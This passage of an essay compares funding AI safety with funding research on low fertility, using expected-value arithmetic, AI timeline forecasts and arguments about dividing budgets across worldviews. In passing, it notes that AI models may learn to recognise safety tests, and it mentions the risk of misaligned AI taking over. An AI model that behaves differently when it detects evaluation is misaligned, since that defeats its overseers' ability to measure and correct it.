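Research on low fertility is tiny compared with research on AI alignment or governance. Spears and Geruso call the basic science neglected. In 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk, recommended a $482,000 grant to a group promoting larger families, though the grant was partly for advocacy. No funding total for the field is available, but a few million dollars would probably make a visible difference.

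An extra $10 million would increase South Korea's public budget for families by 0.04%, or the AI safety workforce by about 3%. A foundation that cares about births should therefore leave benefits to governments and pay for research, such as trials that follow families for about 15 years to see how many children they have in total.

### What anyone can count afterwards

Chance alone would move South Korea's annual births by about 500 from year to year, so a policy that raised births by 1%, or about 2,500, would have an effect distinguishable from chance. Researchers still have to work out what would have happened without the policy, and whether the births are additional or would have happened later anyway. But their answers will improve as the years pass, and a government can stop paying for a policy that doesn't work.

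Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that safety work has prevented. Suppose we think the risk of catastrophe over the next decade is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If the decade passes safely, the chance that the lower figure was right rises only from 50% to 52%, because a safe decade was likely either way. Even a programme that cut the risk from 10% to 1% would therefore be hard to distinguish from a failed one by whether a catastrophe occurred. Funders have to rely on signs such as how often models break their instructions in tests, and models may learn to recognise the tests.

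This affects the two cost estimates very differently. At $250,000 per additional birth, $10 million in family payments would lead to 40 births. If those people and their descendants have children at the same rate as everyone else, that is equivalent to about 1.3 extra births a year forever. The true figure might be several times higher if the payments work unusually well, or zero if parents have the same number of children but have them sooner.

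Now suppose the same $10 million goes to a new safety method. Assume a 16.2% risk of catastrophe, the mean answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Guess that the method addresses a tenth of that risk, that there is a 5% chance developers will adopt it, and that it would remove a tenth of the danger it addresses. The expected reduction is

16.2% × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0081 percentage points

which is worth about 13,000 extra births a year in perpetuity. If each of the three guesses is ten times too high, the answer is 13. If the method mainly helps companies build more powerful systems sooner, it could be negative. Nothing that happens in the next few years is likely to show which of these is right.

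Fertility research has the same weakness. If $10 million had a 1% chance of showing a country like South Korea how to raise births by 10%, the expected gain would be about 250 extra births a year for as long as the policy lasted, before counting the policy's cost. That looks nearly 200 times better than spending the money on payments, but the advantage depends on the 1% figure. Nobody has measured it, so a funder who distrusts the guesses behind AI safety should distrust this one too.

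## How to divide effort when forecasts disagree

When the most important numbers are guesses, backing a single cause can look reckless. The futurist Adam Ford warns against staking everything on a contested forecast. Sumner makes a similar point about public debt, writing that governments shouldn't set fiscal policy on the expectation that they will "win the lottery" with AI. He says this only about fiscal policy, but it applies to birth rates too, which his essay also discusses. A country that lets its workforce shrink because it expects machines to do the work will be in trouble if the machines don't arrive.

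The philosopher Toby Ord defends this position most carefully in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Even Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI soon, spreads his forecast widely: 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. On his forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

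Ord worries that when forecasts disagree, ministers will pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts think it may not erupt. In August 2026 he told the interviewer Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He wants governments to hedge against that while building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

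Slow projects can still be worthwhile under this kind of uncertainty. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same reasoning can be extended to births, though Ord doesn't do so. Interpolating between his median and the top of his interval, on a logarithmic scale, gives about a 35% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by 2052, when children born under a 2030 policy start turning 22. Their contributions to research or government would therefore keep about a third of their value. A project that was four times as good as the alternative before this discount would still be better after it.

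### When one priority should take everything

Investors spread their money because a big loss can ruin them. *Worldview Diversification*, from the large funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), points out that philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. A foundation that backs AI safety and turns out to be wrong has done less good than it could have, but nothing worse happens to it. Dividing the money therefore needs a justification beyond uncertainty, and the one usually offered is diminishing returns.

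Give each cause a weight:

w = probability that the effort matters × size of the effect × chance that the effect lasts

Suppose AI work has a weight of 0.9 and births 0.1, and let x be the share of the budget that goes to AI. If returns are constant, the total good is

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)

Each percentage point of the money moved from births to AI adds 0.008 to the total, so AI should get all of it. AI should still get all of it if the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. The weights already reflect the doubts, so splitting the money would count them twice and lower the total.

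With logarithmic returns, each doubling of a cause's budget adds the same amount of good, and the total becomes

0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln(1 − x)

This is greatest where 0.9/x = 0.1/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.9. The shares follow the weights exactly, 90% and 10%.

Logarithmic returns favor small causes because they make the first dollar in any field infinitely valuable. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, suggested a rule less favorable to small causes. He guessed that in areas such as the risks from advanced AI, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good, which means that good rises with spending to the power of about 0.3.

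| Returns | Good done by ten times the money | Best split for weights of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 times as much | 100% / 0% |
| Square root | 3.2 times | 99% / 1% |
| Karnofsky's guess | 2 times | 96% / 4% |
| Logarithmic | a fixed addition | 90% / 10% |

Karnofsky's rule strongly favors spreading money when causes are roughly comparable. Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten causes, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and that giving a cause ten units does only twice as much good as giving it one. Putting everything into the best cause does 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while giving one unit to each does 5 + 9 = 14. But if the best cause is a hundred times as good as the others, concentrating does 200 and spreading does 109. Karnofsky accepts that his argument fails when one cause is orders of magnitude better.

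Splitting a budget also fails when a project needs a minimum amount of money. A trial that follows families for 15 years is worth little if the funding stops after five, so a funder who divides a small budget may get nothing from either half.

### An early transition and a late one

In this section, the AI transition is early if it comes before 2052 and late if it comes afterwards. The table lists the value of spending the same sum now on each cause. All the numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the comparison, and only their ratios matter.

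| Spending now on | Transition | Size of effect if it lasts | Chance that it lasts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance | early | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| AI safety and governance | late | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Births | early | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Births | late | 10 | 40% | 4 |

AI work is worth less in the late case because other people will have decades to do it and today's methods may not suit the systems of the 2060s. A gain in births seldom lasts in the early case because whoever controls the technology will probably decide how many minds there are. The 40% figure for the late case is generous, since a population gain can fade in many ways.

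If e is the probability of an early transition, AI work is worth 10e + 2(1 − e) and births are worth 0.5e + 4(1 − e). The two are equal when e is 2 ÷ 11.5, or about 17%.

| Chance of an early transition | AI work | Births | With constant returns, fund | With logarithmic returns, AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2 | 3.9 | births | 35% |
| 10% | 2.8 | 3.7 | births | 43% |
| 17% | 3.4 | 3.4 | either | 50% |
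| 43% (expert panel) | 5.4 | 2.5 | AI | 69% |
| 65% (Ord, interpolated) | 7.2 | 1.7 | AI | 81% |
| 83% (Metaculus, October 2025) | 8.6 | 1.1 | AI | 89% |
| 98% (Halstead, extrapolated) | 9.8 | 0.6 | AI | 95% |

On these assumptions, AI comes first under all the published forecasts, including the slowest. Births should get between about a third and a twentieth of the money, depending on the forecast.

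The ranking can change with the assumed values, though. If births are worth 10 in the late case rather than 4, the ranking switches at 46%, and births come first for someone who trusts the expert panel. If instead AI work is worth 4 or more in the late case, births don't come first at any probability.

There is some reason to think AI work keeps its value when the transition is later. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare what effort can achieve if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. All three dates count as early here, but the same reasoning applies to later ones. They multiply the amount of risk someone can remove by how good the future would be without that risk. They estimate that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if automation comes by 2035 rather than 2027. A quick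 transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a slow one makes it more likely that an authoritarian government leads.

So cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour the 2045 case for people who want to improve the future as well as prevent a takeover. They describe many of their inputs as "illegible guesses" and say they might have ranked the cases differently on another day. Even so, their argument makes it hard to defend the first table's assumption that AI work loses four-fifths of its value in a late transition. If AI work kept more of its value, the comparison would favour it further.

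### What waiting costs

Funders can also decide when to act. If they put off alignment work and AI comes early, nobody can go back and do it, whereas governments can still turn to fertility in the 2040s if AI comes late.

Waiting has a price, however. At a fertility rate of 1.66, each generation is about 0.8 times as large as the last. If a generation lasts 30 years, stabilising 15 years later leaves the population smaller by

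1 − (1.66 ÷ 2.07)^(15/30) = 10%

At South Korea's 2025 fertility rate of 0.80, the same 15-year delay would lead to a 38% loss. At today's world rate of about 2.2, it would lead to almost no loss, because that rate is roughly replacement. The 10% loss applies once world fertility has fallen to 1.66.

Suppose now that a funder has one sum to spend today and an equal one in 2042, and that "early" means before 2042. Keep the other assumed values. The funder could pay for AI work now and, if the transition hasn't come by 2042, turn to births then:

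| Plan | If AI comes before 2042 | If it comes later |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, births in 2042 | 10 | 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 |
| Births first, AI in 2042 | 0.5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The 3.6 is the births value of 4, less 10% for the delay. Funding AI first gains 9.5 if the transition is early and loses 0.4 if it is late, so it is the better plan if the chance of an early transition is above 4%. If AI spending is worth 3 in 2042, because researchers can then study systems closer to the dangerous ones, the threshold rises to 13%. The expert panel's figures imply about a 25% chance of AGI before 2042. The option to fund births later is therefore one of the better arguments for putting AI first, and it applies even to people who expect AI to take decades.

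But if AI still looks 15 years away in 2042, the funder can use the same argument to postpone work on births again, and then again. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* stresses that a steady fertility rate below two keeps the population falling. Four postponements at a rate of 1.66 would eventually leave it 36% smaller. Someone who waits for AI should name a date after which they will stop waiting.

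### Why research can't wait as long as spending

Waiting until 2042 also assumes that somebody will know what to do by then. Geruso and Spears told Misra, in *Depopulation would mean fewer people contributing to advancement of knowledge*, that people should start discussing depopulation soon because finding a remedy may take decades. If the search takes 30 years, starting in 2042 instead of 2027 delays the answer from 2057 to 2072. By then world fertility may well be 1.66 or lower, and the 15-year delay would lead to the full 10% loss.

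Counting completed families takes decades because researchers must wait for the women in the study to grow older. AI could analyse the results faster but couldn't shorten that wait, so a bigger budget in 2042 can't make up for starting late.

Geruso and Spears also ask mostly for research, and Life & Letters (2025), a University of Texas magazine, stresses that they propose no policies. So someone who puts AI first can give them nearly everything they ask for while diverting little effort from AI.

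The AI safety and governance field costs about $330 million a year at the staffing estimate used earlier. This calculation assumes that research on long-run fertility gets $3 million and that returns are logarithmic in both fields. If a funder moves $10 million a year from AI to fertility, AI work loses its weight times ln(330/320), or 0.031, and fertility research gains its weight times ln(13/3), or 1.47. The move does more good than harm unless AI's weight is at least 48 times as large. If the funder moves $100 million instead, the threshold drops to about 10 times. Many people's weights would therefore justify the smaller move but not the larger one.

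Population work may take even less away from AI work. MacAskill and Taylor expect a shortage of skilled people to hold back AI safety more than a shortage of money if the transition comes soon, and few demographers would otherwise have been alignment researchers.

But assuming logarithmic returns makes research in a field this small look better than it is, so its chance of success also needs estimating. Given the panel's 57% chance of a late transition, the assumed 40% chance that a population gain lasts and the 10% loss from a 15-year delay, bringing world stabilisation forward by 15 years would raise V, the expected value of the future, by about 2.3%. The safety method costed earlier, also at $10 million, raised V by about 0.01%. To match that, $10 million of fertility research would need about a 0.4% chance of bringing world stabilisation forward by 15 years. That seems too high for a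 single programme, since decades of government spending have not returned any country to replacement fertility for good. However, the safety estimate relied on three guesses, and if each were twice too high, the required chance would fall to 0.05%.

### One donor, many donors, a government

A small donor has no reason to copy the ideal split. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for AI and 0.1 for births, returns are logarithmic, and the two fields already have $330 million and $3 million. The value of one more dollar is the weight divided by what the field already has:

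AI: 0.9 ÷ 330 = 0.0027

fertility research: 0.1 ÷ 3 = 0.033

A donor with $1 million who thinks AI is nine times as important as population size should still give it all to fertility research, because the next dollar does 12 times as much good there as in AI. The answer reverses for payments to parents. South Korea alone spent about $26 billion on families in 2022, and against that total the next dollar does about 700 times as much good in AI as in such payments. People who disagree about whether births are neglected may be thinking of different budgets, either research or payments to parents.

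Coefficient Giving likewise thinks that smaller donors, and those with more conviction, can reasonably stick to one area. Karnofsky said in 2016 that he wouldn't recommend diversifying to someone who gives even $100,000 a year.

The split matters across donors as a group, but nobody is in charge of it. If 50 donors each spotted the gap in fertility research and gave $1 million, fertility research would have $53 million when its ideal share of the new total was only $38 million. To avoid this, donors would need to know one another's plans. Workers face a different choice, since most people can be good at only one of these jobs. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced AI researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on short timelines, while funders should look more towards 2035, because large sums take time to spend well.

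Sumner's warning applies best to governments. A government can run out of money, and it has to pay pensions whether or not AI makes the country rich. It also has reasons to support families that have nothing to do with the distant future, such as reducing child poverty. But rules for AI companies cost very little compared with family benefits, so a finance minister seldom has to choose between them. Governments do have to ration political attention. An AI bill has no effect unless it passes, so a legislature may do better to focus on one law at a time than to divide its attention in the proportions a formula suggests. If only one of the two can have this year's legislative time, the option to wait favours AI.

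### Dividing between worldviews

Coefficient Giving doubts that all good can be measured on one scale, as the weights used so far require. It uses "worldview" for a set of assumptions about what matters, how the world changes and what counts as evidence, and it divides its money among four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a worldview that includes animals. It thinks there may be no neutral way to say which is right, so it funds each largely according to how credible it seems. It accepts that this will not do the most good by any single standard. It also hopes to learn from working in several areas and to change direction quickly when needed.

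Karnofsky also argues from fairness. People with different values who made a deal before knowing which of them would be rich might agree that whoever gets the money should give some to everyone's favourite cause. Under his tenfold rule, a rich funder who cut their own favourite to a tenth of the budget would lose only half the good done there, and could give the same amount to each of nine other causes.

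Dividing money between worldviews does less for births than one might expect, because two worldviews can pick the same cause. Suppose a funder gives 60% to the total view and 40% to a view on which additional lives don't count. The second share won't go to births for the sake of the new lives, and the first will go to births only if they beat AI safety on the total view. If they don't, AI safety gets both shares.

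The practice has critics too. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, shows that fixed yearly budgets can waste money by everyone's standards. Here is a version of his argument with invented numbers:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the last $1 million buys in AI safety | 5 units of safety | 2 units of safety |
| What the last $1 million buys in births | 4 units of births | 10 units of births |

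A funder could move $1 million from births to AI in the first year and the same amount back in the second. If the next million buys about as much as the last, safety gains 5 units and loses 2, while births lose 4 and gain 10. Both end up with a net gain, without anyone having to decide how many units of births a unit of safety is worth.

One fix is to let the worldviews trade with each other. Sempere considers this a hack, because the terms would depend on who bargains hardest. He would rather have funders estimate the relative value of grants in different fields and stick to those estimates. He thinks a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could get better estimates for under $10 million, though he admits that methods for speculative work on the long-term future are still very rudimentary. His example is decisive against rigid budgets, but a funder could still diversify by keeping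 several worldviews and letting money move between years. And if Coefficient Giving is right that some values have no common scale, better estimates won't make those values comparable.

Dividing the money can also become an excuse for not comparing causes. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* defends diversifying on the grounds that rankings of causes depend heavily on philosophical conclusions and that some of the key evidence for these is weak. The evidence may well be weak, but its weakness doesn't determine whether births should get half the money or a hundredth of it, and a funder who splits the budget has to choose a figure.

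That figure implies a comparison between the two causes, even if the funder never made one deliberately. With logarithmic returns, an 80/20 split implies that AI is four times as important as births. Under the values assumed earlier, an even split implies a 17% chance of an early transition. A funder who believes Halstead's forecast and still divides the money evenly would have to value births at about 470 in the late case, instead of the 4 in the table.
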